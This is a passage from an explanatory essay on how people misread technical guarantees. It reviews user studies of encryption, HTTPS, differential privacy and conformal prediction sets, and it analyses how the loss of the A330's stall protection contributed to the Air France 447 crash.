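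This disbelief can lead people to choose worse protection. All but seven participants considered ordinary phone calls the safest way to communicate and ranked text messages (SMS) above messaging apps. More than half reasoned that SMS must be secure because banks use it, but SMS has no end-to-end encryption. Eighteen thought they could protect a secret by sending parts of it through different apps, because no single attacker would intercept them all. They were willing to make an effort for security, but they used their own method because they did not trust the tools designed for it.

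Participants often judged security by things they could observe. The quality of calls and messages influenced 40 of them, and 40 distrusted cheap tools. People weigh a guarantee against such impressions, and poor call quality is much easier to notice than a property of an encryption protocol.

The researchers also showed participants a label intended to help users. It was a scorecard from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation, that rated messaging tools on seven criteria. None of the participants' own rankings matched it. They misunderstood four of the criteria, including the one that distinguishes end-to-end encryption. They thought the other three (published documentation, open source code and independent audits) made a tool less secure, because most of them (51 of 60) believed that security depends on secrecy.

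After this study, the foundation began redesigning the scorecard to sort tools into tiers from "most secure" to "insecure", with text explaining each tool's properties. Tiers are easier to understand than seven technical criteria. But "most secure" leaves out what the tool is secure against, so readers who ignore the text could make the same mistake as the people who took the green icon to mean "safe".

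In 2016, WhatsApp introduced end-to-end encryption for all its users and put a notice about it in every new conversation. For *In Encryption We Don't Trust*, Dechand, Naiakshina and colleagues interviewed 11 people in Germany in 2015 and another 11 in early 2017. Nine people in each group named WhatsApp as a possible eavesdropper on their messages. Six people in the second group had noticed that WhatsApp had introduced encryption but still thought the company could read what they wrote. Only three considered WhatsApp more secure than SMS, and ten said they hadn't changed their behaviour after seeing the notice. The study is too small to rule out a modest effect across WhatsApp's users, but it gives no sign that the notice corrected the main misconception, that WhatsApp can read their messages.

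Some of this scepticism is defensible. Apps such as WhatsApp obtain the recipient's encryption key from the company's server, so the guarantee assumes the server supplies the right key. A dishonest server could supply its own key and read the messages. Users can check for this by comparing a 60-digit number or scanning a code, but only one of the 60 people whom Abu-Salma and colleagues interviewed could explain what such checks are for. A person who says the company could get in if it really wanted to has nearly identified this assumption. The participants mostly had other reasons for their doubts, such as that skilled people can break any code, or that whoever designs an encryption scheme must know how to undo it.

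Akgul and colleagues tried to correct such beliefs with short messages about what end-to-end encryption does and doesn't do. In a survey of 461 people, the messages improved understanding of several points when read in isolation. When the researchers built them into a messaging app and tested it with 61 people over a longer period, they found no significant improvement. People who open an app to write to a friend have little reason to read about encryption. According to McCall and colleagues, Akgul and colleagues also concluded that their explanations may have slightly oversold encryption, so some readers who had underestimated it may have come to overestimate it.

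The people in the password survey seem to have trusted a "mathematically correct" password manager because they associated mathematics with certainty. Those in the messaging interviews distrusted encryption, which also relies on mathematics, but they were judging WhatsApp, hackers and governments, about which they had heard plenty of bad news. Neither group was really assessing what had been proved. If this is right, people could read too much into the same guarantee or disbelieve it, depending on who announces it and what they compare it to.

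### What administrators believe about HTTPS

Operators might do better than consumers, since they have more training and work with the system every day. The closest evidence comes from research on HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts the connection between a browser and a website and checks the site's identity. For *If HTTPS Were Secure, I Wouldn't Need 2FA*, Krombholz, Busse and colleagues (2019) interviewed 18 ordinary users and 12 administrators, whose job includes setting up and maintaining HTTPS.

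The users often confused encryption with authentication, which means checking who is at the other end. Ten of the people Abu-Salma and colleagues interviewed made the same mistake. The users also greatly underestimated what HTTPS protects and ignored or distrusted the browser symbols for it. The administrators thought more in terms of the protocol and its parts, but often didn't understand how the parts work together. Both groups had misconceptions about which attacks HTTPS prevents.

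An administrator who doesn't understand how the parts fit together can misconfigure a website and break an assumption of the guarantee, leaving visitors unprotected without their knowing it. The administrators' mistakes are therefore more serious than the users', even if the administrators made fewer. Their mistakes also suggest that working with a protected system doesn't by itself teach people what the protection covers.

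In the TEE surveys too, participants who had worked in computing or studied it, about a fifth of the total, did no better overall than the others. Across the two surveys, a background in computing made a significant difference in only three of the 88 comparisons, and in two of these the people with the background did worse. With so many comparisons, a few such results could be due to chance.

### Whether stating limits costs trust

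A manufacturer might worry that customers who hear about a guarantee's limits will stop trusting the product. None of these studies tested this directly, because neither the phrase "mathematically correct" nor any of the twelve TEE explanations included a limit. Carreira has planned an experiment that will test it.

The FAQ in the TEE study came closest, with a mild admission that researchers are still working on new ways to make sure that software in a TEE works as expected. Five people said this worried them, and one wrote, "Sounds like there are still bugs". But about two thirds of the 497 participants had access to the FAQ, and as a group they were no less willing to use the technology and felt no less safe than the others.

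An earlier study by Bai and colleagues, which Abu-Salma and colleagues describe, gives better evidence. Participants tried two systems for encrypting messages, one in which they exchanged keys themselves and a more convenient but less secure one in which a central service handled the keys. The researchers explained the security of both. Participants recognised the advantages of exchanging keys for very sensitive messages, but they preferred and trusted the central service for everyday ones. Learning about its weakness helped them decide when to use it, and a warehouse supervisor likewise needs to know when to use a robot.

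A company that states a guarantee's limits will sometimes lose customers. Someone who learns that the research team could sell their medical records may refuse to take part in the study. But the guarantee never covered that risk, so the company would lose trust it had gained through a misunderstanding. The case for stating limits is even stronger with operators and people who work near machines, because they can act on a limit once they know about it.

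The warehouse could replace its "provably safe" sticker with one that reads, "On a dry floor, this robot stops for anything that is standing still. It can hit you if you step in front of it." Nobody has tested this sticker, but it follows what the studies suggest by using ordinary words, describing a specific danger, and stating the limits explicitly. It omits the sensor's range and the reaction time, which a worker can't check. Some workers might rightly trust the robot less after reading it, especially when the floor is wet.

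## Guarantees stated as probabilities

The sticker suggested for the warehouse robot needs no numbers, because on a dry floor the robot always stops for something that stands still. Other guarantees involve probability even when every assumption holds. A statistics office can prove that its tables reveal little about any one household, but not that they reveal nothing. A developer can prove that an image classifier's list of suggestions contains the right answer 90% of the time. To use such a guarantee, people have to know what the probability refers to, and they can't learn that from the number alone.

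### What epsilon limits

Differential privacy is a proved limit on how much one person's data can change what an organisation publishes. The organisation adds random noise to its results, and a number called epsilon (ε) sets the limit. Take two databases, D and D′, that differ in one person's entry. An algorithm A is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

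Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S].

One person's data can make any result at most exp(ε) times as likely. If ε is 0, the factor is 1 and the results don't depend on anybody's data, which makes them perfectly private but useless. An ε of 0.5 allows a factor of 1.65, and an ε of 2 allows a factor of 7.4.

Few people could decide from a factor of 1.65 whether to answer a survey. *What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues, 2023) translates epsilon into odds with an example. A company asks its staff whether their manager supports them adequately. One employee wants to answer "no" but fears retaliation. The company will report only the number of "no" answers, after adding noise. In the worst case, the manager already knows that everyone else will answer "yes", so the true count is 1 if the employee answers and 0 if the employee stays out. Before seeing the report, the manager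 thinks the two counts are equally likely.

The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which has density (ε/2) × exp(−ε|x|). Smaller amounts of noise are more likely, positive and negative amounts are equally likely, and a smaller epsilon means more noise. The manager's best guess is whichever true count makes the reported number more likely. Because the noise is symmetric, the dividing line is halfway between 0 and 1, so a reported number above 0.5 points to the employee.

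If the employee stays out, the report exceeds 0.5 only when the noise does. The probability of that is the area under the density to the right of 0.5:

∫ (ε/2) exp(−εx) dx, from x = 0.5 to infinity, = ½ exp(−ε/2).

With an epsilon of 0.5, this probability is ½ × 0.78 = 0.39, so 39 reports in 100 would point to an employee who never answered. If the employee answers "no", the report falls below 0.5 only when the noise is below −0.5, which also has a probability of 0.39, so 61 reports in 100 point to the employee. With an epsilon of 2, the same formula gives ½ × 0.37 = 0.18, so 18 reports in 100 would point to the employee if they never answered, and 82 if they answered "no".

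| Epsilon | Reports in 100 that point to the employee, who stayed out | Reports in 100 that point to the employee, who answered "no" | The most confident the manager can become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 52 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 39 | 61 | 62% |
| 2 | 18 | 82 | 88% |
| 4 | 7 | 93 | 98% |

The last column follows from the definition. No report can be more than exp(ε) times as likely under one answer as under the other, so a manager who starts at even odds can end at odds of at most exp(ε) to 1.

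The 39 protects the employee, though it may look alarming, because the manager can't rely on a report that so often points to someone who never answered. This number falls as the protection weakens, so anyone who looks at it alone will think that an epsilon of 4 is safer than one of 0.5. Only the gap between the two numbers shows how much the employee risks by answering.

The guarantee is also relative, because it limits how much the manager learns from this employee's answer, not how much the manager knows in total. With an epsilon of 0.5, a manager who was already 90% sure that the employee was unhappy could become 94% sure. If all ten people on a team answer "no", about 96 reports in 100 will show a total above 5, and the manager will conclude that nearly everybody is unhappy, including anyone who didn't answer. Differential privacy permits this because no single answer changes the total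 much. An employee who takes the guarantee to mean "my manager can't find out what I think" is therefore mistaken.

Repetition weakens the guarantee too, because the epsilons of separate reports add up. If the company runs the survey four times with an epsilon of 0.5 each time, the four reports together have an epsilon of 2. The US Census Bureau set a total epsilon of 19.61 for its 2020 redistricting data, but that total covers many statistics, so people can't compare it directly with the epsilon of one count.

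### Descriptions from real use

Organisations rarely give people such odds. Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, news outlets and academic work, and sorted them into six themes. They then chose or wrote a short description for each theme, and none of the six included an epsilon. One called differential privacy the "gold standard", another named Apple and Uber as users, and a third said that joining the dataset carried "almost no risk". The others mentioned statistical noise, described what analysts can learn, or gave a technical definition.

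The descriptions also left out where the noise is added. In the central model, an organisation collects people's exact data and adds noise only to what it publishes. In the local model, each person's own device adds noise before sending anything. In one local method, which works like a spinner, people answer a yes-or-no question truthfully half the time, answer "yes" a quarter of the time, and answer "no" a quarter of the time. People whose true answer is "yes" then say "yes" three quarters of the time, and the rest say it a quarter of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so epsilon is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. A thief who steals these answers learns little about anybody, whereas a thief who steals the data collected under the central model gets everyone's exact data.

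Cummings and colleagues surveyed 2,424 people. Half imagined sharing their salary or medical records, and chose which possible leaks they wanted to know more about before deciding whether to share them. The other half read one of the six descriptions, or none, and judged which leaks could happen.

| Who might learn a person's data | People who wanted to know more | Does central differential privacy normally prevent it? | Descriptions, of six, that made people likelier to rule it out |
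|---|---|---|---|
| Other organisations that receive the data | 60.3% | No | 3 |
| The organisation that collects it | 55.3% | No | 0 |
| Hackers | 52.1% | No | 4 |
| A data analyst at the organisation | 43.5% | No | 5 |
| Readers of published graphs | 40.8% | Yes | 5 |
| Police with a court order | 39.8% | No | 1 |

The local model prevents all six leaks, so the descriptions made people's expectations of a local system more accurate. For a central system, the same words misled them about hackers, analysts, police and other organisations. The promise of "almost no risk" misled them most. It raised the odds that people would rule out a hack by a factor of 2.6, and it was the only description that led them to rule out access by the police. Only the published graphs are safe under both models, and most people weren't worried about those.

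These answers assume a typical system, but some systems differ. Uber, for instance, used the central model to keep its own analysts from looking up customers. Readers of the six descriptions could not tell which kind of system was being described. On average, people correctly judged about half of the leaks under the central model and fewer than half under the local model.

None of the descriptions made people more willing to share their data. Cummings and colleagues suspect this is because a description may reassure people about a different leak from the one they fear. People who read about protected hardware had a similar reason to hesitate, since the hardware did nothing to stop a researcher from selling their records.

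### Telling people the odds

Nanayakkara and colleagues tested whether people do better when they see what epsilon implies. They gave 963 people the story about the manager. One group read the two odds as text, such as 39 and 61 potential reports out of 100. A second group saw the same text with a grid of 100 icons, partly coloured in. A third saw five sample reports for each choice. Epsilon was 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 4. One control group read about a survey with no privacy protection, and another read a description of differential privacy that didn't mention epsilon.

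Nanayakkara and colleagues used "out of 100" throughout because people can misjudge ratios with different denominators, for example by thinking that 1 in 10 is less likely than 10 in 100. They compared participating with staying out while everyone else takes part, since that is usually the only choice a person has and is also the comparison used in the definition. An earlier study by Franzen and colleagues had compared participating with a world in which nobody collects any data.

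Participants judged whether answering "no" made the manager more likely to suspect them, and whether it more than doubled that likelihood. Out of two points, people who read the odds scored 0.57 points higher than those who saw sample reports, and people who also saw the icons scored 0.71 points higher. The failure of the sample reports isn't surprising, because with an epsilon of 0.5 the noise typically shifts a count by two or three, while the two true counts differ by one. If someone draws five reports for each choice, the set with the lower true count will have the higher average about 28% of the time.

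The odds didn't make people feel they understood the protection any better than the description without epsilon did, but they made people more likely to feel they had enough information to decide. People's sense of understanding is a poor guide here, as it was for the programmers who judged assertions.

Willingness to share fell as epsilon rose, as it should. The researchers estimated that the odds of a person sharing were less than half as high at an epsilon of 4 as at 0.1. But people who had seen the sample reports were the most willing to share and understood the risk least, so judging the three explanations by sign-ups would have favoured the worst one.

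The result is encouraging, but participants could answer both questions by comparing two numbers on the page. The questions didn't test whether participants knew that the manager might already suspect them, or that someone could steal the company's unprotected answers.

### Definitions, consequences and pictures

An explanation can state such limits outright. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension*, compared descriptions based on the definition with descriptions of what differential privacy implies for the user. For the central model, the description of implications included the warning that "your personal information may be leaked if the company's database is compromised". A third kind of description followed the data from the app to the company and on to third parties. Between 86 and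 95 people read each version and answered questions about a health app. For the central model, the shares of correct answers were:

| Subject of the question | Definition | Implications | Path of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an attacker could learn | 19% | 87% | 51% |
| What the company's employees could learn | 28% | 41% | 48% |
| What the noise costs in accuracy | 27% | 14% | 49% |

The rise from 19% to 87% is the best evidence so far that people can understand a limit when it is stated. The explanations of protected hardware didn't state any limits. Participants could reread the description while they answered, so the test didn't measure what they would remember a week later.

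Only 41% of people concluded from the warning that the company's employees might be able to look at their exact data, even though the company must have that data if an attacker can steal it from there. An explanation probably has to mention each limit that matters to its readers.

Descriptions based on the definition led people to share more data under the central model than under the local one, although the local model protects them better. When the descriptions spelled out the implications, people shared more under the local model. People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In a separate experiment with 14 descriptions, only 13% of participants rated theirs as hard to understand. Those who did mostly highlighted the words "noise" and "random".

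Pictures can show what noise does. In *Using Illustrations to Communicate Differential Privacy Trust Models* (2022), Xiong, Wu and colleagues used diagrams and maps to explain the central model, the local model and a compromise between them. Participants who saw all three answered 74% of questions about the central model correctly, but 49% of those about the local model. They also preferred the models with stronger protection, but this preference disappeared in a second experiment, where each person saw only one model. The strength of a privacy guarantee seems hard to judge without another one to compare it with.

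A metaphor is more compact than a diagram, but readers interpret it using what they already know. Karegar, Alaqra and Fischer-Hübner (2022), in *Exploring User-Suitable Metaphors for Differentially Private Data Analyses*, interviewed 30 people about several metaphors, including a spinner and a photograph that becomes more pixelated as the noise increases. Most people understood that distortion protects privacy and makes results less accurate. But the pixelated photograph made some think of encryption or assume that someone could reverse the process. One participant reasoned that "it can be made by humans so we can reverse it", much as people in the messaging interviews had argued about encryption. The spinner didn't have this effect, perhaps because nobody expects to recover the truth from a random answer.

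Some participants who saw a blend of many people's photographs thought the blending was enough protection without noise. None of the metaphors reliably conveyed that some risk remains. The spinner also had a drawback in an earlier study by Bullek and colleagues, described by Xiong and colleagues, where 20% of people chose the spinner that protected them least, mostly saying they wanted to answer truthfully.

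### A label for experts

Even specialists can misread a privacy guarantee when its publishers leave out details. *We Need a Standard* (Dibia, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a data release whose unclear wording led experts to think the guarantee was weaker than it was, until the publishers clarified it. Dibia and colleagues propose a label for differential privacy, modelled on food labels, and interviewed 12 experts about what to put on it.

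The experts all wanted the label to include epsilon and related numbers. One of these is delta, a small extra probability that many systems allow on top of the epsilon bound. Eight experts stressed the "unit of privacy", meaning what counts as one entry in the database. A company may claim to protect each user when it only protects each device. If the employee in the survey could answer from four devices, and the company set its noise for an epsilon of 0.5 per device, four "no" answers would shift the count by 4 instead of 1. The odds would then be 18 against 82, as with an epsilon of 2, so the published epsilon would be correct for each device but not for each person.

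The proposed label would also state whether the system is central or local, which would have answered most of the questions in the survey by Cummings and colleagues. The label resembles Cohn's list of what the sellers of a "verified" chip should disclose. The experts disagreed about how much detail to include. Some feared that people would compare two values of epsilon as they compare prices and draw the wrong conclusions. Dibia and colleagues intend the label mainly for auditors, analysts and other technical readers. Their study gathered opinions but didn't test whether anyone reads such a label correctly.

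### Sets of answers with proved coverage

Conformal prediction gives a different kind of probabilistic guarantee. Instead of a single answer, a model returns a set of answers, and a theorem fixes its coverage, the share of cases, on average, in which the set contains the true one. Suppose the warehouse robot has a camera, and a model has to decide whether an obstacle is a shelf, a pallet, a trolley or a person. The model gives each label a confidence score, but these scores are often unreliable. Engineers can turn them into sets with 90% coverage as follows:

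1. They collect n images that the model hasn't seen before and label them correctly.
2. For each image, they calculate how badly the model did, as 1 minus its confidence in the true label.
3. They sort these n error scores and take as their threshold the one in position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up.
4. For a new image, the set includes every label whose error score would be no higher than the threshold.

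With nine images, the threshold is the highest of their error scores. If the new image comes from the same source as the other nine, its error score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten. It is the highest, and so above the threshold, one time in ten. The set therefore contains the true label at least nine times in ten.

The argument holds no matter how good the model is, though a poor model produces larger sets. It requires the new case to be "exchangeable" with the old ones, meaning that shuffling the order of all the cases, old and new, would not change the probabilities.

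The 90% is an average over the choice of the nine images as well as over new cases. The engineers might happen to collect nine easy images and get a threshold that is too strict. The chance that their sets will cover less than 80% of future cases is 0.8⁹, or 13%. Hullman, Wu and colleagues note in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) that this error shrinks as engineers collect more images. Collecting more images doesn't remove the larger problem that coverage can differ between kinds of case.

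### Ninety percent of what?

Imagine that 95% of the obstacles the camera sees are shelves, pallets and trolleys, and that the set contains the right label for 94% of them. The other 5% are people, and for them the set contains "person" only 14% of the time. Overall coverage is

0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.893 + 0.007 = 0.90.

The guarantee holds exactly, yet the set omits "person" in 86 of every 100 encounters with a person. A supervisor who thinks "90%" applies to each obstacle will be badly wrong about the obstacles that matter most. The 90% is an average for cases where nothing else is known about the obstacle, so it doesn't help a supervisor who can see somebody standing in front of the robot.

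This also happens in real systems. In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) applied standard conformal prediction to photographs of 1,081 plant species, most of them rare in the data. The prediction sets were built for 90% coverage, but 421 of the species had coverage below 50%. The sets averaged only 1.57 species, because the common plants that dominate the data are easy to recognise.

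Engineers can require 90% coverage for every species separately. When Ding and colleagues did so, no species had coverage below 50%, but the average set contained 780 species, which is useless for identifying a plant. Their own method compares the model's confidence in a species with how common the species is. It reduced the number of poorly covered species to 180, with an average of 2.57 species per set. Hullman and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual case without further assumptions about the data. Methods that guarantee it for chosen groups need more data.

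Researchers themselves sometimes misread the guarantee. Hullman and colleagues found applied papers that describe conformal sets as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty, and compared this with a well-established mistake about confidence intervals, the ranges scientists publish around their estimates. A method for 95% confidence intervals produces ranges that contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Hoekstra and colleagues showed in 2014 that people, including researchers, take the 95% to be the probability that a particular interval contains the true value.

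A method can have 90% coverage even when 90% is the wrong probability for every set it returns. For example, a program could ignore the image, return every possible label nine times out of ten, and return an empty set otherwise. Its coverage is exactly 90%, but anyone who sees one of its sets knows whether the true label is there, because the full set always contains it and the empty set never does.

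### What people do with prediction sets

Someone still has to choose an answer once the set is given. In a 2023 experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez, summarised by Zhang and colleagues, people who had to choose from the set were more accurate than people who could pick any of 16 labels. People restricted to the set are always wrong when it omits the true answer, but with a well-calibrated model this apparently happened less often than people choosing freely made mistakes. For the warehouse camera, the same rule would stop a supervisor from answering "person" in most cases where a person was there.

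Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether people use the size of a set as a sign of the model's uncertainty. Participants identified objects photographed from awkward angles, emotions in Reddit comments, or types of names in Wikipedia sentences. Some had no help, some always saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw conformal sets with about the same coverage. The conformal sets averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 answers and were smaller when the model was confident. In all three tasks, people who saw conformal sets were more accurate than people who always saw three answers.

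*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports less favourable results from an experiment with 600 people. Each person labelled 16 photographs, either with no help or with the model's top answer, its top ten answers, or a conformal set built for 95% coverage. Four of the photographs were like those the model was trained on. The researchers had altered the other twelve with heavy blur, snow or frost, which made the model much less accurate.

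On the familiar photographs, people given conformal sets did no better than people given the model's top answers, and sometimes did worse. On the altered photographs, the sets gave them some advantage, especially when the sets were small. The sets still covered the altered photographs well because they grew as the model became less certain, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for photographs unlike those used to set the threshold. At the end, participants said they would pay about the same for each kind of help, and if anything they undervalued the conformal sets.

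Differences in design may help explain why the two experiments seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues showed participants the model's confidence scores beside its top answers, and those scores were reliable on familiar photographs. Cresswell and colleagues withheld the scores and the ranking, so the size of the set was the only sign of uncertainty. Their tasks also had only 10 or 20 possible labels, whereas Zhang and colleagues used a collection with about a thousand. For nearly 5% of the familiar photographs, the conformal set contained more than 100 labels.

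Higher accuracy doesn't show that people understood the guarantee. Cresswell and colleagues told participants the coverage, but also gave them 20 practice examples and showed the correct answer each time. People could have learned from experience to trust short sets without thinking about the percentage. That may be a good way to train operators if the dangerous cases come up in practice often enough for them to notice.

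Trust isn't evidence of understanding either. In a small study by Babbar and colleagues, people who saw conformal sets reported more trust than people who saw a single answer. Cresswell and colleagues object that the experimenters picked the images by hand, so the coverage guarantee didn't apply to those images.

Hullman and colleagues argue that nobody has worked out how a person should use a conformal set, because it doesn't show which of its members is more likely. In Zhang and colleagues' study, some participants decided on an answer and then checked whether the set contained it, while others read the set first and considered only what was in it. A cautious operator could treat everything in the set as possible and choose the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Under this rule, the robot should stop if the set is "trolley or person".

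The riskiest use of these sets is to rule things out. Hullman and colleagues describe interviews in which clinicians said they would use sets to exclude critical conditions before choosing a treatment. This is reasonable if coverage is high for those conditions. But serious conditions are often rare, and the plant data show that sets can omit rare things most of the time even when overall coverage is 90%.

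### Opposite mistakes

People who misread differential privacy and coverage guarantees make opposite mistakes. Differential privacy covers every individual, however unusual, and the only randomness is in the noise. It protects the one employee who complains as fully as the nine who don't, but it limits only how much a person's taking part can change the results. A coverage guarantee is about the true value itself, not a comparison, but it holds only on average across cases.

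Correcting one mistake can therefore encourage the other. Someone who has learned that 90% coverage may fail for unusual cases could conclude that differential privacy also protects only typical people, and that the only person with a complaint should keep quiet. Someone who has learned that differential privacy holds for each person could expect a prediction set's coverage to hold for each person too. General lessons about probability are unlikely to prevent these mistakes, because both people understand what a probability is but misunderstand what it applies to.

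An employee who overestimates the protection can't take back an answer once the manager has the report. The supervisor, however, can still look at the obstacle, and will if they know that the set often omits people.

In both cases a second number would help. Nanayakkara and colleagues showed people the odds with and without their answer, which makes it hard to mistake a relative bound for an absolute one. For the camera, the display could read "the set includes the right label for 90 obstacles in 100, but for only 14 people in 100". None of these studies tested such a display, and engineers may not have the data for it. In the plant collection, 69% of the species had fewer than ten test photographs, too few to measure how often the sets miss them.

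## When the conditions of a guarantee stop holding

Unlike the people in these studies, operators often don't have the wording in front of them or time to think about it when a condition of a guarantee fails.

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, stalled at about 38,000 feet and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The A330's computers normally prevent a stall whatever the pilot does with the controls, but they had stopped doing so less than a minute before the stall, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The BEA, the French accident investigation agency, used the flight recorders to reconstruct the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

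### What the computers prevent

A wing produces more lift as its angle to the oncoming air (the angle of attack) increases, up to a certain angle. Beyond that angle, the wing stalls and lift falls. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

A330 pilots steer with a side-stick, and computers translate its movements into movements of the control surfaces according to rules called control laws. Under "normal law", the computers also keep the aircraft within safe limits, which engineers call flight envelope protection. One of these protections keeps the angle of attack below the angle at which the wing stalls. The BEA states this almost as a theorem: "When this protection works, the aeroplane can not stall", even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. With too little thrust the aircraft will still descend, but without stalling.

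The words "when this protection works" refer to conditions, one of which concerns airspeed. The A330 has three separate systems for measuring it, and the computers use the middle value. If one value strays too far from the other two, the computers reject it and average the rest. If those two also disagree, the computers reject them and switch to a version of "alternate law". They also switch if the speed they are using drops by more than 30 knots in one second, a test designed to detect ice in several probes at once. In alternate law, no protection keeps the angle of attack below the stalling angle. Instead, a synthetic voice warns the pilots by repeating the word "stall".

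This protection is engineered and isn't a published theorem, but it is still a fair test of whether people can work with a guarantee. Like a mathematical guarantee, it has a simple conclusion and technical conditions, and when a condition fails, the operators must notice and take over a job that the machine has always done. A proof wouldn't have helped flight 447, because any theorem that assumed reliable airspeeds would have stopped applying at the same moment. The pilots were much better prepared than most operators. The two at the controls had 9,483 flying hours between them, and both had practised flying in alternate law in a simulator.

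### From the autopilot to the sea

The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The less experienced one, in the right-hand seat, was flying.

| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The control law changes to "alternate 2B". The pilot flying takes the controls and pulls the nose up. |
| 5–8 s | The stall warning sounds twice, briefly. |
| 11 s | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds", then "alternate law protections". |
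| 31 s | The left-hand display shows the correct airspeed again. The aircraft has lost about 50 knots while climbing. |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot flying selects maximum thrust and pulls the nose up. |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns. Within seconds the warning stops, having sounded for 54 seconds. |
| 4 min 23 s | The recordings end. |

During those 54 seconds, neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning or the shaking that accompanied the stall. The procedure at the time was to apply full thrust and reduce the angle of attack. The pilot flying applied full thrust but increased the angle of attack.

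One of the co-pilots had noticed and announced the change of control law. In the terms used earlier for the stopping theorem, he could repeat the statement and perhaps knew its limits, but neither pilot responded correctly when the assumption failed. If an examiner had asked them after 20 seconds which control law the aircraft was in, at least one would probably have answered correctly.

The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds and the right-hand one for 61 at most. When the continuous stall warning began, two of the three speed measurements were correct again, but the control law remained alternate 2B until the end of the flight. So the pilots couldn't conclude from correct speeds that the protection had returned. Designers can have good reasons to keep a protection off after a fault, but operators then have to know that the guarantee doesn't return when its conditions hold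 again.

The stall warning also depended on a condition, a measured speed of at least 60 knots. Below that speed, the computers treat the angle of attack as invalid and stop the warning, which prevents false alarms when there is too little airflow for the sensors. As the aircraft fell with its nose up, the measured speeds dropped below 60 knots and the warning stopped, although the angle of attack was around 40 degrees. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling up, which was the wrong action but stopped the warning. By this time it was probably too late to recover, but this pattern must have made it even harder for the captain to work out what was happening.

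### "PROT LOST"

When the control law changed, a message on the cockpit's central screen included the words "PROT LOST". This was partly wrong, because the computers still protected the aircraft's structure from excessive loads. Some versions of alternate law also keep weaker protections against flying too fast or too slowly. In version 2B, the computers provide neither of these and also stop calculating and displaying the speed limits. But the message is the same for every version. According to the BEA, the only explicit sign of the difference was a small red flag beside the speed scale. To know which protections remained, a pilot had to notice the flag and remember what it meant.

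The pilots also had to work out the cause themselves. The computers had rejected the airspeeds as inconsistent, but no message reported this. The messages listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. One gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which the BEA thinks could have suggested that the main danger was flying too fast.

The pilots also could not feel through the stick that a stall was coming. In a conventional aircraft, a pilot who wants to hold altitude while losing speed has to keep pulling back, and the pull is a clue that a stall is near. An A330 in alternate 2B needs no such pull, and with too little thrust it can slow down until it stalls without anyone touching the stick. Regulators had accepted the absence of this clue because the protections were there to prevent a stall, but the clue was still missing when the protections were gone.

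The same reasoning had affected training. The BEA notes that a training manual for the aircraft described practice in recovering from unusual attitudes as unnecessary because of the protections. In both cases people used the guarantee to justify removing something pilots would need when it failed. This may be reasonable if failures are rare enough, but it makes over-attribution more harmful, because the operator has fewer other ways to discover the mistake.

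All three pilots had practised handling unreliable airspeeds in a simulator within about the previous year. But that exercise took place at low altitude and produced no warning messages, and Air France pilots told the investigators that it caused little or no surprise. Stall exercises also took place at low altitude, where a pilot sees the speed fall well before the warning sounds. At cruising altitude, the A330 normally flies within about 1.5 degrees of the angle of attack that triggers the warning. The simulators couldn't reproduce a fully developed stall because nobody had the flight data to program one.

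The pilots had therefore learned in training that alternate law existed and what the stall warning sounded like, but they hadn't experienced losing the protection in cruise, without notice, amid many other messages.

### How much the belief explains

The BEA suggests that the pilot flying may not have fully understood the change of control law. He may have held "the common belief that the aeroplane could not stall", in which case a stall warning would have made no sense to him. The first, brief warnings came before the other co-pilot announced alternate law. The investigators similarly suggest that he could have dismissed them as irrelevant if he thought the aircraft was still in normal law.

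Nobody says anything of the kind on the recording, and the BEA gives several other explanations. The pilots were startled, which could account for the first abrupt pull on the stick, but the investigators found it harder to explain why the pilot kept pulling.

The pilot may also have thought the aircraft was going too fast. Pilots learn to fear overspeed, and many associate it with shaking, although an A330 shakes in this way only near a stall. The recording supports this explanation best, because he said "I have the impression we have speed", reduced the thrust to idle, and tried to extend the speed brakes on the wings.

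Another possible influence is the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot where to steer. The bars disappeared when the speeds became inconsistent and then came back, indicating a climb. A pilot following them would have kept the nose up. The two short warnings at the start may also have made the long one less credible. The pilots may not even have registered the warning, because another alarm had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds.

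These explanations are compatible. A pilot who believes the aircraft can't stall has more reason to interpret shaking as overspeed and to trust the flight director over the stall warning. But pilots can make the same mistake without this belief. The Boeing 727 had no Airbus-style stall protection, yet in 1974 a Northwest Airlines crew flying one with iced-up speed probes took the stall warning for a sign of excessive speed, tried to slow down, and stalled.

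Other Airbus crews provide a second comparison. The BEA studied 13 earlier incidents in which A330s or their sister aircraft, A340s, lost reliable airspeeds in cruise. All 13 aircraft went into alternate law, at least temporarily, and the stall warning sounded in nine cases, but every aircraft stayed within its safe limits. The investigators also compared crews' accounts of 17 similar events and found that many crews had considered the stall warning inconsistent with the situation. Since this misconception was common among crews who landed safely, it can't by itself explain why one crew crashed.

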